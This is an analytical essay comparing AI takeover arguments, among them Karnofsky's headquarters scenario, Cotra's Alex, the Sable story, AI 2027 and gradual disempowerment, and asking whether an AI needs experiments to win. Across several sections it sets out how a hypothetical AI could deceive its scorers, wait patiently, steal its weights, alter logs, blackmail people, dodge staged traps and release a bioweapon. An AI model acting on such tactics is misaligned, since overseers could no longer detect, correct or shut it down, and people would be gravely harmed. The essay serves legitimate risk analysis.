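Yudkowsky and Soares mainly cite Einstein as evidence that a good enough reasoner can sometimes do without new experiments. In May 1919, Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson tested general relativity by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse and measuring how far the sun's gravity had bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this test took eight years to arrive, but that the wait didn't delay any real progress because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right. General relativity correctly described a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

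Other scientists gave Einstein little credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because the observations were older than general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares call the rule that only new observations count as evidence a "crutch" for people who are prone to hindsight bias or might cheat, and say a better reasoner would not need it. They add that a civilization with satellites could have tested the theory with clocks in less than a day.

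The history differs slightly from their account. The eight years begin in 1911, when Einstein used an earlier, incomplete theory to predict how much starlight would bend. His figure was half the right one. He corrected it in 1915, when he finished general relativity, without observations from an eclipse. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but anyone who had built a machine using the 1911 figure would have built it wrong.

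Einstein also had excellent data. He needed no new observations because astronomers had spent generations measuring Mercury's position precisely enough to notice the drift. According to the nanobot critic, nobody has made the relevant observations for new kinds of nanomachine.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for data may slow an AI down, but that this constraint is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". They don't say how much weaker. If an AI needed two years instead of Sokolsky's thirty, the constraint would be a lot weaker, but people who noticed would still have two years to act.

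### Whether knowing the rules is enough

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, makes a more abstract argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. Ruthenis thinks many people believe that an agent can become good at some things only by doing them. He thinks this belief leads people to say both that developers can't align an AI without first having one to experiment on and that an AI can't invent nanotechnology without extensive practice.

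Ruthenis uses a toy model in which an agent looks for the action most likely to achieve its goal in a given environment. Contrary to those who think the agent also needs trial runs, Ruthenis says that the goal and the environment are enough to find this action. If the agent knows how the environment responds to each action, it can work out which one is best, and trial runs add no information.

Ruthenis gives the example of tic-tac-toe. Suppose you forgot the game completely and someone explained the rules again. You would see almost at once that the centre is a good first move, because it keeps the most options open. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two. You wouldn't have to play a hundred games with random openings to learn this. In the same way, a mathematician who hears a few new theorems in a familiar field can see roughly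 how to use them.

Ruthenis thinks practice seems indispensable to humans because it is usually the way to learn how an environment works that takes the least effort, and because our brains put more resources into quick habits than into slow abstract reasoning. A superintelligence would have much more capacity for abstract reasoning, so it could handle unfamiliar fields, including nanotechnology and social manipulation, on the first try.

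The weak point is the assumption that the agent already knows *E*. A commenter objected that people who insist on experience think *E* is what you have to learn from experience. The commenter wrote that nobody claims engineers need no theory, only that they need some contact with reality, and that Ruthenis had not named one major engineering breakthrough made without such contact. Ruthenis had conceded in the essay that in practice we aren't given the rules and have to infer them from outcomes.

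In reply, Ruthenis admitted that the essay should have dealt with cases where the structure is hidden, and used rockets as an illustration. You could build a rocket that works the first time, without prototypes, by learning the relevant laws from small experiments, including many that have nothing to do with rockets. Ruthenis thinks people could work this way, though they don't because it would cost far too much.

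This is a retreat from the claim that thought alone is enough to the claim that an AI could choose different experiments. But it may be more worrying, because if an AI can learn what it needs from experiments that don't resemble the thing it wants to build, people watching for prototypes won't notice much. The nanobot critic, by contrast, believes that only experiments on nanomachines yield the necessary data about them. Neither side has shown how far knowledge carries over from one kind of experiment to another, and the answer is probably different for rockets and for machines the size of bacteria.

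Another commenter applied Ruthenis's claim to pinball, arguing that nobody could play an unfamiliar table expertly from a photograph, because small bumps and worn bumpers change the ball's path. A superintelligence wouldn't need the thousands of games a human needs, but it would have to send the ball over the whole table or scan the table with sensors. The commenter concluded that an AI could greatly reduce the number of experiments but not eliminate them. Ruthenis replied that scanning the table isn't practice, so the example fits the model. Ruthenis also thought nanotechnology was an easier case than pinball, because the bumps on one table affect nothing else while the laws of physics affect everything. Existing data might therefore already be enough to determine how to build a nanomachine. Ruthenis described this as an informal judgement.

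An agent that knows the rules may still be unable to work out what follows from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody has calculated the best first move. AlphaZero's games against itself gave it no information that the rules didn't contain, but they spared it a calculation too large to carry out. A commenter made a similar point about engineering. Nobody can simulate a rocket engine or a stock market from the laws of physics alone, so people use simplified models, and most of the experiments they need are for finding out which simplifications are safe. The toy model covers only the amount of information an agent needs, not the computation required to use it.

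Ruthenis argues that if practice isn't strictly necessary, humans should also be able, in principle, to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that this is possible in principle. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but that without it we would need something like a century of unlimited retries. He therefore expects a superintelligence to do without most of the trial and error he thinks humans need, which is consistent only if the gap between the two kinds of mind is very large.

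### The protein argument of 2008

Yudkowsky answered the nanobot critic by citing the track record of similar objections. He said people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve the protein folding problem, which is to work out the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. They could point to many weak forces in delicate balance and to fragile intermediate states. He had thought this was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for special proteins, chosen because they fold predictably. Then AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, solved it for proteins in general, a result he said the critic's style of thinking would have ruled out.

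The precedent weakens some of the critic's reasons for doubt more than others. One reason was that simulating the whole machine would take too much calculation. A sceptic could have said the same about proteins in 2008 and been wrong about what followed, since AlphaFold predicted their structures by another method. Yudkowsky's inference is fair here, because a proof that one method needs too much calculation doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

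The critic's main reason, the lack of data on how the parts behave together, would not have ruled out AlphaFold, because biologists had already determined many protein structures by experiment. Yudkowsky himself describes what happened as "a kind of brute statistical force on deep patterns in an existing database". In 2008, a sceptic who reasoned like the critic could have said that protein prediction was possible given enough examples, so AlphaFold's success is not evidence against the critic's reasoning.

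Yudkowsky also argues, without relying on AlphaFold, that an AI designing its own machine can choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. Most molecules may be too complicated to predict, but that doesn't matter if a few simple ones are enough. The critic agreed that amino acids are simple building blocks, but still expected that finding the right molecules and putting them together would take a lot of laboratory research. A forecaster's record on proteins is weak evidence about whether chemistry offers enough predictable parts to make a self-copying machine.

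AlphaFold is also only one case. It shows that confident doubts about what AI can compute are sometimes wrong, but to know how often, one would have to list the problems that seemed out of reach in 2008 and count how many still are. Yudkowsky picked protein folding at the time because he thought it was the hardest step, which makes it a better test than an example chosen afterwards.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

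The founders of Mechanize complain that the case for catastrophe has no agreed text, but they make a more serious complaint in the same essay. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions. They mainly attack the theory that AIs trained by present methods will end up with alien goals. They say a theory that predicts nothing about systems before superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, it could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

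They also deny that humans will get only one try. In their view, AIs will go through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, they are hard to control but can't conquer the world. People will be able to find and fix problems during that stage. Someone who believes a superintelligence could figure out how to take over mostly by thinking has reason to expect the stage to be short or uninformative. So the claim that a superintelligence would need few experiments matters to their argument, but they don't examine it.

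Their complaint about falsifiability applies to that claim too. The 2008 prediction was about what a superintelligence could do, so if researchers had still been unable to predict protein structures in 2022, Yudkowsky could have correctly said that nobody had built one yet. Such a failure therefore could not have counted much against his view, even though AlphaFold's success could support it.

A commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical. The commenter wrote that there are good reasons to expect that dangerous behaviour won't appear in weak systems, or will be easy to correct in them, and that when researchers do produce it early in an artificial setting, people dismiss it as a toy. The reply is fair, since a claim can be true before anyone can test it. But a logical argument is only as reliable as its premises, and "existing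 data are enough to design this machine" is a premise about the physical world.

The claim that better reasoning can replace experiments is easier to test than a claim about hidden goals. If it is true, AIs should need fewer rounds of laboratory work for a given result as their reasoning improves, and researchers can count the rounds. A steep fall in that number would support Yudkowsky and Soares long before anyone built a superintelligence. If reasoning improved greatly and the number hardly changed, that would be evidence against them, although they could still say that the fall comes later.

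## The case that an AI could take over by learning as it goes

RobertM expects that an AI will be free to run experiments. If he is right, it matters much less how far reasoning can replace them. In the best-known takeover stories of this kind, the AI gets a lot of practice, often with permission. Each story also includes something the AI can't practise, and the stories differ in what happens if that part goes wrong.

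### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes an argument that relies less than most on AIs being clever. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that AIs can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. He argues that they could still defeat humanity because there could be so many of them.

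He adapts his figures from an earlier report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the computing power used for training could run copies for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to pay for more copies.

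In Karnofsky's story, the company that built the AIs uses them to make money and find ways to run more copies. Other firms adopt them, and some AIs end up operating robots or military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People catch a few of them stealing or exploiting security holes, but nobody stops using AI because of it. Karnofsky compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on their government.

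The AIs are most exposed while they lack a safe place to run. Most of their servers are in a few places, and people who realised what was happening could attack those places or switch the servers off. So the AIs need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, fake the records of a company's own servers, or make a deal with a government. From there they would earn more money, build factories and develop weapons until they could fight everyone else.

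The AIs would practise almost all of the skills involved at work, with their employers' approval. They could also try to set up several headquarters and lose some of them, but they would have to hide their general aim until at least one was secure. After that, Karnofsky thinks, people might hesitate to attack even if the AIs were plainly seeking independence, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

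With 300 million workers, the AIs could run many projects in parallel, though a chip factory would still take as long to finish a chip. They might win with large quantities of fairly ordinary equipment. Karnofsky's argument depends more on coordination. He asks readers to assume that AIs consistently work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for another essay. But AIs would find it hard to practise conspiring safely, because one that approaches the wrong colleague could expose them all. In an 80,000 Hours interview from 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles would involve coordination, for example between AIs at different companies.

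Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help. It would leave a lot of computing power unused, and a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself with little competition. Karnofsky thinks this situation is in many ways more dangerous than having many AIs.

### An AI that trains on its own work

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) tells the story of a company, Magma, that trains an AI called Alex. In a laboratory without internet access, people score Alex's work on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns to look safe at all times, and to mislead the people scoring it whenever that earns a higher score. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research into chips, robots and AI, and keeps training Alex on the results.

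With full permission, the copies of Alex find out by trial and error which designs work, and the profits pay for more copies. Decades of innovation happen within months. Magma's researchers can no longer follow the details, any more than someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They score Alex on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually Alex expects that a coup would succeed, and it attempts one.

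Alex might strike too early. Cotra imagines that Magma would then give the attempt a very low score and train Alex on similar cases. She expects this to make Alex more patient, because training can punish only the attempts that people detect. A successful coup has to happen fast enough to stop the engineers from changing Alex's scores, but Alex may get more than one chance.

Alex gets that second chance only because Magma retrains it instead of shutting it down for good. Cotra assumes Magma is this careless to see what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim that a real company would be. Retraining might also remove Alex's wish for power instead of teaching it patience. People would have trouble telling which had happened, because Alex would behave well either way until it had a real opportunity to take power.

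Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, this training method is enough to build it, and precautions stay basic. She expects events to move more slowly than in her story. In her main forecast, AIs improve over many years, mostly by learning on the job. They would get far more practice than Alex, but people would also have longer to study weaker versions.

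### Sable's one night

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on intelligence than Karnofsky does, but the AI in their book also learns from practice and runs into obstacles. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic gives Sable some hard math problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Sable uses most of the run to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. The book estimates that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version.

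Sable concludes that it could achieve more if it escaped, but it has no internet access. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on the thoughts that helped to solve the problems. So while it solves a few of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have. It could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture, but it doesn't because a proof would attract attention. Sable has one night, and the run ends before it can see whether the trick worked. Of all the stories, this one comes closest to a one-shot plan.

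After that night, Sable gets plenty of feedback. Copies working for Galvanic's customers steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and start a hidden copy on 2,000 GPUs. Others take remote jobs, run scams, bribe biologists and sabotage rival AI projects. They can't reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. Sable also wants to become more intelligent, but it finds that further training would change its goals and that it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. So it puts this off and experiments with narrower, obedient versions of itself.

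One of those versions designs a virus that gives people cancer. Copies of Sable then produce the cures, and people accept robots as replacements for the workers who have died. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns how its own mind works and makes itself superintelligent. It experiments with molecular machines only after that, and the experiments take about a week.

In *AGI Ruin*, molecular machines defeat humanity. But Sable builds them after it has won, so the objection that they would need years of prototypes doesn't apply to its victory. The virus is easier to doubt, because the study guide mentions no trials of it on people and Sable can't recall it. If it killed too many people too soon, nobody would be left to run the power stations that Sable still needs. Sable can correct for this to some extent, because it controls the cures.

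Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of the story as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they say they were trying to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They think Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once. The slow version is useful here because Sable takes over even though it can't do so by thinking alone.

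### Getting caught and carrying on

In *AI 2027*, a story by the AI Futures Project, a company uses AIs to do more and more of its research and discovers that one of them, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending, researchers patch the visible problems and let Agent-4 keep working. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, and AIs spend the next few years building a robot economy with official approval. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

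Agent-4 has to get its design for Agent-5 past people who already suspect it. The AIs also release the weapons only once, but by then they run so much of the economy and the armed forces that people might not survive even if the weapons worked poorly.

The table compares the four stories with the three meanings of "without trial and error".

| Story | Must the AI do without experiments? | Must nobody see it fail? | Must the decisive move work the first time? |
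|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No | People can see scattered incidents, but not the general aim until a headquarters is safe | Probably not, if the AIs have several bases |
| Cotra | No | No, if the company only retrains it | Not always, since a failed coup may lead only to retraining |
| Sable | No | Yes, at least until a copy is running outside the company | Mostly, though Sable controls the cures |
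| *AI 2027* | No | No, people catch Agent-4 and keep using it | Probably not, since the AIs already hold most of the power |

None of the stories requires the AI to succeed without experiments, so RobertM was right on that point. But the writers also decide how the humans react, so a story in which people catch an AI and keep using it isn't evidence that real people would.

### Whether practice would come that easily

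One critic read Karnofsky's and Cotra's essays alongside *AGI Ruin* and complained that all three skip the practical difficulties. The critic doubts that adding researchers would speed up science much. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in progress. Weapons also take a long time to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the critic says such projects depend on know-how that people gain only by doing the work. An AI that wanted to kill humanity with a new bacterium would have to test it on living things, including humans, to be confident it would work the first time.

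The critic also doubts that an AI could recruit an army of helpers. Napoleon and Genghis Khan owed much of their success to personal presence and a record of victories. An AI communicating by text or video would lack that presence, and if it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. Governments could also freeze its money and blockade any territory it held.

The best reply is that the longer stories already include learning by doing. Alex works for a company that gives it real projects and wants them to succeed, rather than working secretly with helpers it found online. A commenter who answered the critic made a similar point about persuasion, arguing that future AIs will probably have had practice from reading the whole internet and talking to millions of people. The commenter added that many people have ruled through others without holding any title. The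 commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic might say three to ten years, which would mean they disagreed less than it seemed.

The critic accepts that an AI might accelerate research if it could first reshape societies and economies, but says this would already require extensive control over human affairs. Cotra's story doesn't really conflict with that, because people hand Alex the control. The objection about know-how is therefore stronger against a fast, secret takeover than against one that grows out of ordinary business. It still affects Cotra's timing, because if new machines still took fifteen years to develop, what takes months in her story would take decades, and people would have many more opportunities to change their minds.

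Karnofsky's headquarters scenario is more vulnerable to this criticism. He would answer that people would hesitate to blockade AIs that can hit back, but that works only if the AIs have their weapons before anyone thinks of a blockade.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The stories also differ in how many AIs have to take part. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and each needs something different to end in disaster:

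- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without help from any other. Disaster requires only that this AI tries.
- **Coordination:** a group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate. All of them have to try, and they have to act together.
- **Short-term correlation:** humans would lose control if a set of AIs all sought power harmfully within a short period, even without coordinating. All of them have to make that choice within the period.
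- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen even if the AIs' bids for power were spread over a long period. People would have more time to notice and correct each one.

Roughly speaking, Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as a single agent if they work toward the same outcome in the world. By that standard, 300 million copies with a shared goal could hold a unilateral advantage, but copies that each cared about their own survival would have to coordinate.

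He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, so that none gains a unilateral advantage. But that resistance may depend on other powerful AIs, which could join the one they are meant to restrain. Cutting off secret communication between AIs might prevent that, but they could still act separately at about the same time, for example if a war or natural disaster improved many AIs' chances of success at once.

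One AI's open attempt to take over could have the same effect. Other AIs might join in to share the gains, or act because they expect people to tighten controls afterwards. This complicates titotal's argument about warning shots, because a failed rebellion warns people about AIs in general but also gives the other AIs a reason to act. If those AIs are already strong enough together to take over, people may have little time to use the warning.

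Carlsmith adds in a footnote that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of probability, and that each AI in a series may have a better chance than the last. Suppose three successive AIs would have chances of 5%, 10% and 20%. If each tried, humans would survive all three attempts about 68% of the time, and would then have had three serious warnings. If all three waited, humans would face the next, stronger AI without those warnings.

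### Whether the AI has only one try too

*We will be around in 30 years* claims that an AI, too, has only one try at taking over. Oddly, the best support for this claim comes from Yudkowsky, who argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a project can be one-shot even when its parts are not. If he is right, a takeover is also one-shot. An AI that fails to break into five hundred computers can keep trying others, but it can't redo its first war against humanity.

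The AI's position is most like that of humans early on. If Galvanic had discovered what Sable was doing on the first night, the story might have ended there. The contributor who made the claim also pointed out that an AI can't trust everything it learns about the world, because people may have faked some of it, and an apparent chance to escape could be a test. The AI even shares part of the alignment problem, since an AI that builds a more intelligent successor has to give it the right goals. Sable needs three years to find a way around this problem.

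The comparison fails when the AI can wait. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that in many ways the best strategy for an AI would be to "do absolutely nothing". It would stay helpful, honest and harmless while people trusted it with more and more work and made it more capable. It would get all its practice from doing its job well, and by the time it acted, it would be writing everyone's code. Humans can't wait in the same way while companies keep building stronger AIs, and Karnofsky thinks many of those companies don't want to slow down. An AI facing a rival or an imminent shutdown would lose this advantage, as titotal's argument suggests.

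Failure also has different consequences for the two sides. After a failed takeover attempt, an AI might lose some copies or go through another round of training. People can recover from many failures too, but not from a successful takeover. Carlsmith notes that the danger continues after people get the first critical try right, because someone may then build an even more powerful AI. Since one successful takeover is enough, people need every such AI to refrain from taking over.

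Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to show what it means to have only one try. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest, where its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through. The Germans got through quickly, and France fell. But the Germans couldn't rehearse against the real French army either, and they won. They could choose when and where to attack, while France had committed itself to its defences years before. An AI that can wait would have a similar choice.

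People usually hope to avoid this position by correcting an AI as they go. Yudkowsky warns that this can fail, using the example of the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they never regained contact and couldn't send a fix. People who rely on monitoring and retraining could also lose their ability to correct an AI if it gains control of either. Sable does this when it breaks into Galvanic, replaces the weights of the company's next model and alters the logs.

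Humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which people prepared for in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. In a forum exchange, Yudkowsky used invented numbers to explain why he doesn't expect this to work for AI. Suppose that 24 things change between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. Researchers see early signs of twelve, deliberately produce six more, and miss the other six. If those six defeat a third of the safety measures, Yudkowsky says, everyone dies. Someone replied that the remaining two-thirds should be plenty if the measures back one another up, since a single working alarm could be enough to stop an AI. That is true if the alarms fail independently, but less reassuring if an AI is looking for a way past all of them at once.

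An AI's rehearsals would leave out some features of the real attempt too. But the AI could study us more easily than we could study it, because the people it works with every day mostly behave naturally around it, while a misaligned AI would have a reason to behave well whenever it thought people were watching.

People can set traps for an AI by staging small temptations, such as an unguarded copy of its weights or a human who offers to rent it a server. An AI that needs a hidden copy or a headquarters has to take an opportunity like these at some point, without knowing whether it is genuine. An AI that follows Karnofsky's strategy of doing nothing can turn them all down. As Cotra points out, people can't safely stage a situation in which civilisation is really at the AI's mercy, so a patient AI might wait for one.

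## The case that catastrophe needs no plan at all

Some writers think people could lose control of the world even if no AI ever tried to take it. In their accounts, firms and governments adopt AI because it does useful work, and once enough of them have, nobody can reverse the result.

### Getting what people can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this case in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks catastrophe probably wouldn't come from a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. The first half of his essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that grows out of the difference between two kinds of task.

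You can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error alone can't teach you to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. You have to understand what you are doing and why it should help. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising someone's wealth on paper and giving them more control over resources.

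Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to improve performance on measurable tasks much faster than on others. Companies would use it to raise profits, and would eventually do so mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Police forces would use it to make people feel safe, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers tricked them into thinking their money was changing the world.

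For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. A city that judged its police by the number of complaints could survey victims instead. But as the system grew more complicated, choosing good measures would become too hard for unaided humans. They would have to leave that to AIs as well, and those AIs would also pursue something measurable. In the end, anyone attempting a large reform would face opposition from millions of systems, each working toward its own simple target.

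Sokolsky and titotal treat the need for trial and error as an AI's weakness, but in Christiano's story AI gets its strength from trial and error. People lose out because trial and error can't teach anyone to give them what they really want. The experiments can also happen openly. No security team will investigate a company for testing two versions of an advertisement, because that is ordinary business.

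The story depends on AI remaining much better at tasks whose results can be measured than at tasks whose results can't. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* reads Christiano as assuming that this gap is far wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions, and doubts that the resulting disaster is likely enough to worry about. An AI that was as good at helping Bob think as at persuading him would ease the problem, but somebody would have to check that it was really helping. The easiest check is to ask Bob whether he is satisfied, and an AI can learn to influence his answer directly.

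In the second half of the essay, some AIs do seek influence. They behave well while that gains them influence, then stop during a war or natural disaster, when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. These AIs don't need a shared plan, so the danger resembles Carlsmith's short-term correlation, but it is closer to a takeover than the danger in the first half. Christiano presents both as dangers we face if researchers don't solve "intent alignment", which roughly means getting AIs to try to do what their users want.

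### Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that solving this problem for each AI would not be enough. They think today's economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they treat people badly enough. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

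In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century. Most people can buy what they need because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money no longer goes to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets its AI decide, so it has to do the same or fail. Expectations speed this up, because if students think AI will soon do most accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will then need the AI more.

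This could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. AIs that write, recommend and pass ideas to one another would weaken that safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training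 data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, and it spread in large part because it fascinated people, so it is at most a faint early sign of a culture that doesn't need humans.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes on AI profits would behave the same way. Automated police and surveillance could also let it break up protests before they grew.

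Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, government and culture can run in either direction, so a healthy government might not rein in a bad economy, and a healthy culture might not rein in a bad government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape law and public attitudes, and AI companies have the same incentive to oppose rules that would cost them money.

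Fixing one system can also weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it protects the public from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people read and believe. Giving voters more direct control would make the government more responsive, but would also make it easier for a harmful cultural trend to become policy.

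A firm tries an AI in one department, keeps it if it saves money, and then tries it in the next. If the AI fails, the firm goes back to employing people or goes bankrupt, and its competitors learn from the mistake. This trial and error makes the economy as a whole better at doing without people, even though nobody is aiming for that. No AI has to design anything in secret, so the argument would hold even if someone proved that no AI could plan a takeover.

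The sceptics' evidence about slow factories still bears on when disempowerment could happen. As long as a factory needs people to bring in materials and finish the assembly, its workers have some bargaining power. If robots that can replace them are thirty years away, full disempowerment may be too. But the delay wouldn't help anyone uncover a plot, because this kind of catastrophe doesn't involve one.

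### Collapse from many small failures

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning the world into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

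Her example, set in 2040, combines problems that might each have been survivable alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust one another or their governments can't organise repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

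In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the systems people depend on stop working, while in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, those systems may work better than ever but no longer serve people. In both, the disaster results from many decisions by people and institutions pursuing other goals.

The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story is an exception, because somebody has to organise it. If a human does, it is misuse, meaning that people use AI to cause harm on purpose. Elsewhere in the story, small private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. In such cases humans supply the plan and do the trial and error. They already have hands and equipment, so they can test a design, see what went wrong and ask the AI for another. Their experiments take time, and the police may catch them. But the AI only has to answer questions well, and attackers who don't care whether they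 survive don't need to replace the world economy first.

### Whether people would stop it in time

If the harm comes slowly and in public, people should have years to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow things down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were.

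He also doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and in different ways. People in one region might see what went wrong in another and avoid it.

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. A government with automated security forces could suppress a revolt, and a country that restricted AI would fall behind countries that didn't. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too much as a side issue. But his own best examples, the machine-breakers, are not very encouraging, since he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also doesn't conclude that people will be safe. He expects serious conflict between groups that depend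 on AI and groups that lose by it, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause some of the worst disruption. He disputes that people would lose power smoothly, but a turbulent loss of power could be just as dangerous.

People might also misread the early signs. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified economic model in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, then collapse before automation is complete. The model is not a forecast, but in a world like that, workers would have little reason to protest until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

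Later, reversal might be too disruptive. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Only the second obstacle depends on AIs that resist, so the first would remain even if the AIs were perfectly obedient. The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a further obstacle, from a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which is that people delegate to AI because they are less efficient, then lose the abilities they would need to take the work back.

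MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which presents only its author's own views, gives the most detailed account of why people would not reverse course. The author imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has staff who check every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns much more. The author also imagines a hospital where AI raises the number of patients saved each week from one hundred to two hundred. Going back to the old way, which everyone had recently accepted, would now mean letting a hundred people die every week.

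Shutting down a technology can be politically infeasible even when everyone knows how to turn it off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute. The essay's author expects much stronger opposition to any attempt to shut down AI.

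The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Americans in 1931 were refusing to pay for a tribute, not for protection from a danger. In 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks to slow covid-19, without a world authority to force them. But those governments could count the sick and the dead, whereas economic statistics might show record growth even as humans were losing control of the economy.

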